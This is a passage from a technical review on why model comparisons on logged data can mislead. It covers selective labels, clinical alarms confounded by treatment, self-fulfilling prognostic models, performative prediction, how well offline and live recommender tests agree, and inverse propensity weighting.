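| Rank1-32B | 66.0 | 80.1 | 18.1% |
| Rank1-14B | 64.8 | 77.6 | 17.7% |

The three Rank1 models moved from the bottom three places to the top three. Pooling bias would produce this pattern, since these models had the most unjudged passages and most of those turned out to be relevant. However, Rank1's developers also made the new judgements, and they changed some existing labels as well as filling gaps. The results don't show how much of the gain came from each.

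Adding missing labels does not always change which model scores best. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) compared neural systems with BM25, a much older method that scores documents by the query words they contain. Over 78% of the newly judged results were relevant, so the original labels had missed many relevant results. Yet after the new judgements and a clean-up of the collection, BM25 still led every neural system by at least 6.7 points of nDCG.

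Missing labels can also distort tests of the language models that read search results. Such a model should answer if the retrieved documents contain the answer and decline if they don't. A convenient test treats the answer as absent if none of the retrieved documents has a relevance label. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, checked this assumption with four search systems, using language models to judge the documents' contents. With the weakest system, 28% of the result sets without a labelled document contained the answer. With the strongest, 72% did, so the test would often penalise a model for answering correctly.

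The choice of test changed which method appeared best at recognising when the answer was missing. Under the convenient test, the best method was a score from the search system, which is not based on what the retrieved documents say. On the strongest system's results, the three language models had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54, close to guessing. When Kochergin and Konovalov used the judgements of content instead, two of those models reached 0.72 and 0.68.

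An unjudged document can still be judged years later, unlike a rejected loan, so researchers can fill the gaps when a new system retrieves documents without labels. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tests a way to do this cheaply with computer programs that grade passages. Rankings based on the better version of these grades had a tau of 0.93 to 0.94 with rankings based on NIST's labels. But NIST's labels come from pools, so this agreement doesn't show that the programs would correct a bias in the pool. A more relevant check left some systems out of the pool and used the programs to grade the passages that lost their labels as a result. The nDCG of those systems changed by less than 0.005 on average.

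## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A hospital alarm is meant to change what happens to the patient, whereas reviewing a post does not change whether it breaks the rules. When a correct alarm leads to treatment that keeps the patient well, the hospital's records show an alarm followed by no event, just as they would for a false alarm.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem "confounding medical interventions". Its example is TREWS, a system that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. TREWS led doctors to order antibiotics sooner and more often, and it reduced deaths and organ failure. When a correct warning helped save a patient, the records don't confirm that the warning was correct.

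### A hospital alarm that looks worse than its replacement

Suppose that 100 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The incumbent model flags 80 of them, staff treat all 80, and treatment prevents deterioration in half. The hospital records 60 deteriorations, 40 among flagged patients and 20 among patients the incumbent missed. A challenger model would flag the 20 patients the incumbent missed and 50 of the 80 it flagged. Treatment works equally well on the patients both models flag and on those only the incumbent flags.

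| | Would deteriorate untreated | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|
| Both models flag | 50 | 25 |
| Only the incumbent flags | 30 | 15 |
| Only the challenger flags | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |
| Incumbent's sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Challenger's sensitivity | 70% | 75% |

The incumbent is better, but the challenger scores higher on the log because treatment has removed half of the events that only the incumbent would catch and none of those that only the challenger would catch. The challenger comes out ahead once treatment saves more than a third of the patients who get it, because fewer than 20 of the incumbent's 30 extra cases then remain in the log. If treatment always worked, sensitivity measured on the log would be 0% for the incumbent and 100% for the challenger.

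The log distorts precision in the same way. If each model also flags one healthy patient for every patient in danger, both have a true precision of 50%. Measured on the log, the incumbent's precision is 25% (40 of 160) and the challenger's is 32% (45 of 140).

The covariance formula does not detect this problem. Every patient has a recorded outcome, so the selection probability is 1 for everyone and the covariance is zero. The recorded outcome here is not the one the models should have predicted, but the formula assumes that it is.

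Leaving out the treated patients makes the comparison worse. Only the 20 missed patients would remain as events, and the incumbent flagged none of them. In a real hospital, staff leave some flagged patients untreated, but Feng and colleagues point out that the untreated are still mostly patients with low predicted risk. Giving more weight to the few high-risk patients among them requires estimating how likely each was to go untreated, which is hard because doctors' trust in an alarm changes. With TREWS, whether doctors responded to an alert depended on their experience with earlier ones.

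Feng and colleagues use untreated patients to check whether a model is getting worse. The hospital tracks how often untreated patients with the same predicted risk deteriorate. Doctors' unrecorded reasons for treating some patients may bias this rate, but if the bias stays constant, it cancels out when the hospital compares rates over time. It may not cancel out in a comparison of two models that give the same patient different risks.

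The alarm log favours a challenger that disagrees with the incumbent, whereas a recommendation log favours one that resembles it, because users can only click on what the incumbent showed them. Both effects can occur in one hospital. If doctors test only flagged patients for sepsis, they will miss some cases among the rest, which makes the incumbent look more accurate than it is. Successful treatment of flagged patients makes it look less accurate. The hospital can't tell which model its log favours without knowing the size of each effect.

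### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

Doctors can also respond to a prediction in a way that makes it come true. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so the centre decides to treat only them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

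In an invented example, the centre has 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. When the centre treated everyone, the model's AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy it rises to 0.71, even though 20 more patients die within six months. A challenger that ranked patients by how much radiotherapy would help them would put those with fast-growing tumours first. It would direct treatment to the right people, but its AUC for survival on the new records would be only 0.29.

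AUC can therefore rise after deployment when a model harms patients and fall when it helps them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when each happens in a simple setting, where the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and now decides whom to treat by a single yes-or-no feature.

| Whom the hospital treats now | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
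| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The hospital alarm belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy model in the last. In simulations of this setting, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even when treatment did not work much better for one group than for the other. The table may not hold for hospitals that already treated some patients and not others before they used the model, which is true of most hospitals.

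Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, is no better as a sign of success. The radiotherapy model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive. That mismatch shows that something has changed, but a model that saved lives would also produce a mismatch. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment has either changed no treatment decisions or changed only decisions that did not affect outcomes.

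### The outcome under a stated treatment policy

To compare two models fairly, a hospital has to specify which treatment the predictions assume. For an alarm, the natural choice is no extra treatment. Let Y(0) be what would happen to a patient without the treatment and Y(1) what would happen with it. The hospital needs E[ℓ(f(X), Y(0))], the average error in predicting the untreated outcome, but its log contains Y(0) only for untreated patients and Y(1) for everyone else. In the alarm example, Y(0) is a deterioration for the 40 patients whom treatment saved, but their records look the same as those of flagged patients who were never in danger.

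*Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) defines the target more generally, as how well a model's predictions would match the outcomes if every patient had followed the same treatment strategy. It mentions a review that found 13 studies of predictions for specified treatments, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed.

Treatment is a form of selection because Y(0), the outcome without treatment, is missing for every treated patient, just as repayment is missing for every rejected applicant. Correcting for it requires the same two conditions, outcomes missing at random and overlap. Overlap here means that every kind of patient had some chance of going untreated. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) likewise requires that at least some people in the data went untreated. If a hospital treats every flagged patient, the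 overlap condition isn't met for those patients.

Treatment can distort a comparison of models even if no model has ever been in use. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did die less often in the hospital data, probably because doctors had given them intensive care. But the model was meant to identify patients who could safely stay at home, where asthma patients would not have had that care. On the hospital's log, this model would score better than one that rated asthma patients as high-risk, although the second model would be safer to use when deciding whom to send home.

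van Geloven and colleagues call what such a model predicts the risk "under current care". QRISK3, a British model of heart disease risk over ten years, has the same limitation. Its developers ignored whether people began taking statins during those years, so a person may appear to be at low risk because similar people later started treatment. British doctors use the score to help decide who should start statins.

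Good predictions of Y(0) don't guarantee the best results for patients either. In the alarm example, the incumbent saves 40 patients. The challenger would save 25 of the 50 patients that both models flag, plus some of the 20 that only it flags. If treatment would save more than 15 of those 20, the challenger would save more lives despite its lower sensitivity. The log has no data on this, because staff treated none of the 20.

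A hospital that wants to compare patients' outcomes must also specify how people will use the model. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three steps: the doctor considers the recommendation, the doctor decides, and the patient gets the treatment or doesn't. The hospital needs to know which patients doctors override the model for, as well as how often, because overriding it mostly for high-risk patients has different consequences from overriding it mostly for low-risk ones. Routine records may show only the last step. If a patient got the recommended treatment, the doctor may have followed the model or chosen the same treatment without looking at it.

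### Which measures missing outcomes distort

A deployed clinical model can also determine which outcomes the hospital learns. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 patients at a time and a model with access to each patient's true risk. They hid some of the outcomes in five ways and recalculated the model's performance.

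| Outcomes recorded more often for | AUC | Precision | Apparent calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group in particular | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Patients who are hard to classify | 0.68 | 0.63 | Correct |
| Patients who are easy to classify | 0.91 | 0.85 | Correct |
| Patients without the condition | 0.84 | 0.61 | Predicted risks look too high |
| Patients with the condition | 0.84 | 0.86 | Predicted risks look too low |

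When recording depends only on a patient's features, patients with the same features have the same true risk whether or not their outcomes are recorded. Calibration therefore doesn't change, but the mix of easy and hard patients does, which shifts AUC. When recording depends only on the outcome, the recorded positives and negatives are random samples of all positives and all negatives. AUC doesn't change, because it compares a random positive with a random negative, but precision and calibration do, because they depend on how common positives are. When recording depends on both features and outcome, AUC, precision and calibration can all change.

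Corbin and colleagues recovered the correct figures in all five cases by weighting each recorded patient by the inverse of that patient's selection probability. They had set those probabilities themselves, but a hospital would have to estimate them, and in the last two cases the probabilities depend on outcomes the hospital hasn't seen.

The study also simulated the use of three models at Stanford's hospitals and clinics. Each predicted whether a blood test (for hematocrit, troponin I or sodium) would give an abnormal result, and an alert told the doctor not to order the test if the model was confident that the result would be normal or confident that it would be abnormal. If doctors follow these alerts, the hospital never gets the results that were easiest to predict. The models' AUC on the remaining tests was up to 20% too low. A hospital might abandon a useful model because its AUC dropped,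 even though the drop was caused by doctors following the alerts. Withholding a random 5% of the alerts and counting each of those tests 20 times recovered the true AUC, though estimates become less precise when fewer alerts are withheld.

Corbin and colleagues assessed one model at a time. *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* simulates a comparison of two models for fertility clinics, which learn whether an embryo leads to a pregnancy only if they transfer it. Both models had an AUC of 0.76 over all embryos. Among the embryos the first model selected, its AUC was 0.59. The second model's AUC on those same embryos was 0.74 if the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.25, and 0.66 if the correlation was 0.75. Hand and Adams found the same pattern with credit scorecards.

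### When doctors withdraw life support

After a cardiac arrest, many patients are in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients from one American registry. For 1,429 of them, the outcome under continued treatment was unknown because treatment was withdrawn or another fatal event, such as organ failure, occurred.

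Counting all those deaths as failures to recover would train a model to predict when doctors give up, much as labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter trained Kreditech's scorecard to copy past refusals. For each of these patients, Shen and colleagues instead used at least three experts' estimates of the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. They measured each model's AUC and Brier score on the patients with known outcomes, and its average distance from the experts' estimates on the rest.

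| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Gradient boosting trained on known outcomes and expert estimates | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network pulled strongly towards expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

An analyst with only the known outcomes would see no meaningful difference in AUC between the models, and the Brier score would favour the first. But more than half of the patients have no known outcome, and for them the first model's predictions differ from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points. If the experts are right, most of these predictions are too optimistic.

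Agreeing with the experts doesn't by itself make the third model a better choice. Of the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, so predicting 68% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.218, far better than 0.407. The model gets close to the experts largely by giving almost everyone a low chance of recovery. Shen and colleagues also stress that the experts' estimates are opinions, not outcomes. If the experts share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment, a model that agrees with them will repeat it. The study shows that the log can't be used to choose between these models, but it can't establish which one is right.

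### Models that shift their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of models whose use changes the data. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) is the population that results from using model θ, and a model's *performative risk* is its average error on its own D(θ). The challenger's performative risk is J(challenger, challenger), which a log collected under the incumbent can't supply.

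A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data collected while it is in use, no other model of the same type has a lower error. Retraining it on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on data collected during its own use. The difference matters for choosing a model because no other model of the same type can have a lower error than a stable model on the stable model's log, even if it would do better once deployed.

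Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises it by a quarter of a point. An incumbent model that forecasts 76.7% is exactly right, because its forecast raises the chance to 76.7%. Its average squared error is 0.179. A challenger that forecasts 90% has an error of 0.197 on the incumbent's log. If the challenger replaced the incumbent, however, the chance of heads would rise to 80% and the challenger's error would fall to 0.170, which is lower than the incumbent's.

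The challenger would win because it makes the coin more predictable, even though its forecast is 10 points too high. Lower error of this kind may not benefit anyone. A bank that pushes risky borrowers into default by charging high interest rates also makes their behaviour easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if small changes to a model cause only small changes in the population and the error rises steeply enough as the model moves away from its best setting. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case with stronger effects, in which retraining and other methods that seek a stable model settle on the one with the highest performative risk.

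These results assume that the organisation sees every outcome its model produces. Valdrighi and colleagues removed that assumption in October 2026. In their toy example, the lender's records favour the wrong weight even if applicants don't react to the model. If the weight can be anything from 0 to some maximum, retraining on approved applicants always picks the maximum, while retraining on all applicants would pick 0. The new model approves the same one in ten applicants as before, so further retraining never corrects the mistake.

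They propose retraining with a cautious upper limit on the error for rejected applicants, based on bounds for how likely those applicants are to repay. They tested this method in a simulated lending market where each decision changed applicants' credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The method ended closer to the stable model than retraining on approved applicants alone. Adding data from earlier rounds to ordinary retraining hardly helped. A doubly robust estimator, which combines weighting with predicted outcomes, diverged, possibly because a strict cut-off leaves no overlap between approved and rejected applicants.

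The bounds depend on how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues assumed this rate was known in their main experiments. A lender with a strict cut-off can't learn it from approved applicants alone, so in a further test the researchers estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

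## How often logged rankings agree with live results

A company that runs A/B tests can check how often its logged rankings were right, because each test shows which model did better with real users. Few companies have published this comparison, and their results range from a complete reversal to agreement on 97% of pairs.

### Popular stories on a Swiss news site

Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014), in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, found that recommending the most popular stories on the news site was the best strategy on logged data but the worst one live. Recommenders based on context trees, which adapt to what a reader is doing on the site, raised the live click-through rate by up to 35% and made visits 2.5 times as long.

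*Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics* (Maksai, Garcin and Faltings, 2015), a follow-up from the same laboratory, describes its swissinfo data. The logged part has 227,000 clicks by about 188,000 users, made while no recommender was running. The live part has 168,000 clicks, split almost equally between three algorithms. One recommended random stories, another recommended the most popular stories, and the third recommended stories chosen by a context tree. Each recommended three stories at a time from the 200 most recently visited articles.

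No recommender was running when the site collected the log, so one can't have caused the reversal, though the site's front page may have influenced what people read in a similar way. The main problem was that the logged test measured how well a model predicted the next story a reader would open. A popular story is a good guess, but recommending it achieves little if the reader has already seen it or would have opened it anyway.

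Maksai and colleagues also used logged measures to predict how each algorithm's click-through rate would change over time. At swissinfo, predictions based on accuracy alone had a typical error of 0.00050, slightly worse than assuming that the rate never changed (0.00046). Adding measures of how varied, unexpected and wide-ranging the recommendations were reduced the error to 0.00020. The best weights for these measures differed between sites and algorithms, and the researchers found no formula that worked for all of them.

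### Clicks, saves and sales

Pinterest's Related Pins feature recommends images, called pins, related to the one a user is viewing. To test a new ranking model on logged data, engineers have it rescore the pins users saw in past sessions, then check whether the pins users acted on get higher scores. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) compares the results of this test with A/B tests of several past changes. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a model's precision at every level of recall, was "extremely predictive" of clicks and close-up views. But the team had trouble predicting saves, the main target of its live tests.

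Liu and colleagues don't report the number of changes or any correlations, so it is hard to know how strong either finding is. Saves may simply be noisier. When the team looked at two pins from one user's session, they could not confidently tell which one the user had saved. The test also covers only pins that the incumbent showed. Pinterest used it as a sanity check and a rough estimate of a change's effect.

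The German online retailer OTTO found closer agreement in a live experiment in 2024. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, trained one neural network with an adjustable trade-off between predicting clicks and predicting orders. They tested five settings for two weeks, each on a random fifth of users, with 26.5 million impressions in total. They compared the live results with two measures computed from logged data. Recall was the share of clicked items that the model had ranked in its top 20, and order density was the share of those items that the user later ordered.

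| Logged measure | Live result | Change in live result for a 1% rise in logged measure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Click-through rate | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

A retailer that chose its model by recall would therefore have gained clicks but lost some orders per click. It would still have sold more, because clicks rose by more than orders per click fell.

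The intervals are narrow because Wilm and Normann counted every impression, but the logged measures took only five values. The results show that the five settings differ, but a model with another design might not fit the pattern. Recall rises and order density falls across the settings, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

### Comparisons across many models

Amazon has published the strongest result in favour of logged tests. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of search rankers, drawn from 113 models. The live tests used interleaving, which merges two rankers' results into one list and compares how many units customers buy from each. The logged test used about two million past searches. The best logged measures, versions of nDCG based on purchases, picked the live winner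 in 94% of all pairs and in 97% of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant live difference. These figures imply agreement on about 9 of the other 13 pairs, where the live winner is uncertain.

Agreement depended on the choice of label. When Wang and colleagues replaced actual purchases with each product's estimated chance of purchase, agreement across all pairs fell to between 62% and 75%. They had corrected those estimates for the product's position on the page, so reducing one source of bias does not guarantee a better ranking of models.

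The 94% is also hard to judge without knowing how often the production ranker won. If most pairs compared it with a challenger and most challengers lost, a test that always favoured the production ranker would also agree with most of the live results.

In *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023) found much weaker agreement at four retailers and a video service. They ran five versions of one algorithm on each service for 18 days. Ordinary recall picked the version with the best live click-through rate 12.9% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. A modified recall that gave popular items less weight and used only a user's earlier behaviour to predict later behaviour picked the best version 34.3% of the time.

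These percentages match 9 and 24 successes out of 70 (five services times the 14 list lengths the team tried). With only five independent comparisons, neither figure is clearly different from chance. The better measure was also the best of 42 combinations, chosen after the live results were known.

According to Data Science Central, the travel site Booking.com compared 46 pairs of models, and most of the new ones did better on the log. But the size of the improvement had little correlation with the change in the share of visitors who made a booking.

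### Company reports from 2026

Several companies now use AI agents to write and test changes to their recommenders, which greatly increases the number of logged comparisons. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) reports that agents at Meta tried 1,097 changes to a model that suggests searches and accepted 325 of them. Only the final model, which combined the accepted changes that had survived, went into an A/B test. It increased the number of searches by 0.23% (± 0.15 percentage points). This result shows that the process as a whole improved the model, but not how many of the 325 changes helped.

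Some of the changes the agents kept were probably useless. The agents kept a change if it beat a retrained copy of the current model by 0.0005, a threshold based on the average difference between such copies in earlier runs. If those differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, about one useless change in five would pass by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the final model improved on the log by 0.0224, about 45 times the threshold.

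An earlier version of the system scored changes by how well they predicted clicks. This gave too much weight to easy cases, in which the user was clearly looking for one particular result, and the gains did not reliably appear in live use. Li and colleagues switched to a measure that gave 70% of the weight to what users did after clicking, because earlier experiments had shown that this agreed better with live results.

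*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports 1,586 logged evaluations and nine live launches at the Chinese company NetEase. All nine launches improved at least one of three main measures. But engineers had chosen which candidates to test live, and the company did not keep complete records linking logged results to launches, so nobody can calculate an agreement rate. Zhang and colleagues also warn of a "ratchet", in which a lucky result is accepted and the changed model becomes the baseline for later experiments. A series of such results can look like steady progress.

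Other reports give partial evidence:

- At YouTube, *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) reports that changes made by agents, screened on logs and then tested live, did better on average than 64% of the past six months' manual launches on a company-wide measure.
- At LinkedIn, *PAIR* (2026) found that a new way of selecting candidates for recommendation improved live results, but by less than the logged test suggested, because a second model still decided their order.
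- At Pinterest, *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) tested a model that decides when to fetch shopping pins. Replaying past requests predicted almost exactly how often it would do so, since the model controls this directly. Agreement was usually low for another measure, possibly because the effect on it was so variable.

All this evidence also has a selective-labels problem, because companies mostly run live tests on challengers that did well on the log and so rarely learn whether a challenger they rejected would have won. Testing only the better candidates also narrows their range, which can weaken the correlation between logged and live results. Companies also choose which comparisons to publish. Kasalický and colleagues say that few studies compare logged and live results, and that most of those cover a single dataset.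 However, the advertising company Criteo has published a comparison with 39 live tests.

### The case for the ordinary logged test

Logged tests are much faster than live ones. Meta's agents evaluated their 1,097 candidates in 31 days. Testing each one live for a week, one after another, would have taken 21 years. Live traffic is also limited. OTTO's *Offline Ranking Validation* explains that its search team can test only a few candidates at a time, so it needs a way to choose them. Logged tests also keep broken models away from customers.

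Simulations suggest that tests on logged data can identify the recommenders that do better live. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tried eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. In most of these, they collected 100,000 initial ratings, tested the recommenders on them, then let each recommender choose items and retrain until it had 200,000 ratings. In every environment, recommenders with better offline scores tended to earn higher average ratings from simulated users. Beyond a certain point, however, better offline scores brought little increase in those ratings.

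The eleven recommenders included one that had access to the true ratings and one that guessed at random, and such extremes make a correlation easier to find. More importantly, Krauth and colleagues drew the initial ratings uniformly at random to remove the effect of an incumbent recommender. Their results therefore show how well an offline test can work without selection, but provide little evidence of how well it works on a production log.

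Even then, the recommenders' ranking depended on how much data they had. LLORMA scored poorly when trained on 80,000 ratings but did well live from the start, when it had all 100,000. In a separate run that started with only 1,000 ratings, a method that had been among the best with plentiful data did worse than a simpler version of itself.

Logged tests are safest when the new model differs only slightly from the current one. Suppose a new recommender would fill 98% of places with the same items as the old one. The log already contains users' responses to those items. If the items it replaces were no more popular than average, and replacing them doesn't affect clicks elsewhere, the company would lose at most about 2% of its clicks, even if nobody clicked on the replacements.

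When a lender changes its model only slightly, the log alone can prove that the new model is better. Suppose the lender approved 70% of applicants, and the new model is half a percentage point more accurate than the old one among them. The new model must then be more accurate overall if the two models disagree on fewer than about 1.2% of rejected applicants (0.7 × 0.5% ÷ 0.3).

### Where the case stops

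Keeping the change small limits both the possible loss from choosing the wrong model and the possible gain from choosing the right one, but it doesn't show which model is better. In the recommender example, the models differ in only 2% of places, and the log may have no responses to the new items there.

A few hundred minor changes may also add up to a model that behaves quite differently from the incumbent whose choices produced the log. The log is then a poor guide to the finished model, even though it was useful for judging each change.

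Finally, a test meant to remove poor candidates can also remove good ones that score badly on it. In the simulations, a neural recommender called AutoRec did barely better than random at first, then quickly matched the best model once it could learn from responses to its own recommendations. In the KuaiRec comparison by Parajuli and colleagues, the model that did best on dense feedback had an nDCG that rounded to zero on the ordinary test. A company that tested only its top few candidates live would have missed both models.

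### Finding the cause of a gap

Selection is only one possible reason a challenger wins on the log and loses live. An A/B test has flaws too, but its records can help separate the causes. Like the old test set, the control group's records come from the incumbent's choices, while the other group's records come from the challenger's.

| What to compare | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| The same case's features, as calculated live and as recalculated later | Production computes features differently |
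| The incumbent's error on the old test set and on the control group | Drift over time |
| The challenger's lead on the old test set and on the control group | Leakage, if the incumbent's error has not changed |
| The challenger's lead on the control group and on its own group | Selection, or predictions that change outcomes |
| The challenger's lead on the test measure and on the business goal, both live | A measure unlike the goal |

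Checking the features first makes sense because wrong inputs would distort every other comparison. The company can store the features and scores it calculates live, then recalculate them for the same cases with the software it used for the logged test. Since the cases are the same, neither selection nor drift can explain a mismatch. But Liu and colleagues at Pinterest explain that fixing a bug in how the company calculates a pin's category could make recommendations worse, because the ranking model had learned from the flawed version.

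Drift means that the cases, or how they turn out, have changed since the company collected the test set. If the selection rule is still the same, a clear change in the incumbent's error points to drift. Drift may affect the two models differently, so the company should compare them again on the control group's records. If the challenger no longer leads there, its lead on the old test set is out of date.

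Leakage means testing a model with information it won't have in use. For example, a lender's file might include the number of calls from its debt collectors, which is always zero when someone applies for a loan. A challenger that relies on this number will do very well on old records and badly on new applicants, while an incumbent that doesn't use it will do about equally well on both. The usual precaution is to test models only on information that existed at the time of each decision. This was one of the two changes that Kasalický and colleagues made to ordinary recall.

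The company can isolate the effect of selection by running the same test on both groups' records. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, and their records cover the same weeks, so apart from chance the records differ only because the groups were served by different models. If each recommender scores better on the records produced by its own recommendations, exposure is distorting the test. In lending, a model may instead have a lower AUC on the loans it was used to approve, because those loans cover a narrower range of its scores (range restriction). This comparison can't separate selection from the effects of acting on a prediction, such as treating a patient after an alarm.

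A poorly chosen measure can mislead even in a live test. At swissinfo, Maksai and colleagues distinguished the share of page visits that a recommender predicted from the share of its recommendations that readers clicked. The first measure counts a correct prediction even if the reader found the story without help. If a new model scores higher than the current one on the first measure but lower on the second, among the same readers, better sampling would not solve the problem.

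A company can also check for selection effects before any live test by dividing the log into bands of selection probability and comparing the models within each band. If the difference in loss is about the same in every band, its covariance with selection probability is small and the overall ranking is probably reliable. If the challenger's lead shrinks as selection probability falls, it may disappear among the cases with no recorded outcome.

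This check needs enough records in the lowest band. In the earlier example of a lender with 1,000 applicants, Model B led by 15 percentage points among applicants with short credit histories, but only 30 of them got loans. The standard error of that lead is about 12 points, so the lender could easily miss it. With ten times as many applicants, the standard error would be about 4 points and the lead would be clear. The check also requires approved applicants to resemble rejected ones in the same band, and they may not if loan officers used information that isn't in the file. Applicants whom the lender never approves aren't in any band, so the check doesn't cover them.

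## Reweighting logged cases by their chance of selection

Comparing two models within bands of selection probability shows whether their ranking is at risk. An analyst who knows the probabilities can also correct the overall score by giving more weight to the kinds of case that the log rarely includes. If a lender approves one in ten applicants with short credit histories, each one it approves can count as ten in the score.

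### Dividing by the selection probability

Let ℓᵢ be a model's loss on case i, pᵢ the case's selection probability, and N the number of cases in the target population, recorded or not. The weighted estimate of the average loss is

(1/N) × Σ ℓᵢ/pᵢ, summed over the recorded cases

Survey statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting, and machine learning researchers call it inverse propensity scoring, or IPS. To see why it works, let Sᵢ be 1 if the log includes case i and 0 if it doesn't. The case then adds Sᵢℓᵢ/pᵢ to the sum. If the lender could repeat its decisions many times, Sᵢ would equal 1 in a share pᵢ of the repetitions, so the case would add pᵢ × ℓᵢ/pᵢ = ℓᵢ on average. Adding these averages over all N cases and dividing by N gives the average loss over the whole population.

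*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) gives this proof for recommenders. It notes that the proof holds even if one selection affects another, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. However, every pᵢ has to be above zero, and the analyst has to know its value.

They also show that weighting can correct a wrong ranking. They filled in every missing rating in a small MovieLens dataset, treated the result as the truth, and then hid 95% of it. A one-star rating was 64 times less likely to stay visible than a four- or five-star one. They compared two sets of predictions that were perfect except that the first gave five stars to some films that deserved one, and the second gave five stars to the same number of films that deserved four. The second set's true average error was much lower, at 0.026 stars against 0.102, but its error on the visible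 ratings was higher, at 0.173 against 0.011. Over 50 repetitions, the weighted estimates averaged 0.026 for the second set and 0.102 for the first, matching the true errors.

Weighting can still misorder two sets of predictions when their true errors are close. Two other sets had true errors of 1.306 and 1.320, but the errors calculated from the visible ratings were 0.912 and 0.387, which is the wrong order. The weighted estimates averaged 1.304 and 1.314, which is the right order. But each estimate typically varied by 0.012 to 0.015 between repetitions, about as much as the true gap, so a lender or a film site with a single log could still get the order wrong.

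### What the weights cost

In the example with 1,000 applicants, the main segment has an approval rate of 95%, so each of its 665 approved applicants gets a weight of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The 30 approved applicants with short histories each get a weight of 10, because the approval rate for their group is 10%.

| | A's errors in the log | A's errors, weighted | B's errors in the log | B's errors, weighted |
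|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main segment | 66.5 | 70 | 79.8 | 84 |
| Short histories | 12 | 120 | 7.5 | 75 |
| Total | 78.5 | 190 | 87.3 | 159 |

Dividing the weighted totals by 1,000 restores B's true lead of 3.1 points.

That lead depends on 30 people. B makes 4.5 fewer errors than A among them, which becomes 45 after weighting and exceeds A's advantage of 14 in the main segment. If B had made only one fewer error than A among the 30, A would have come out ahead.

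The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, which for weights wᵢ is

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

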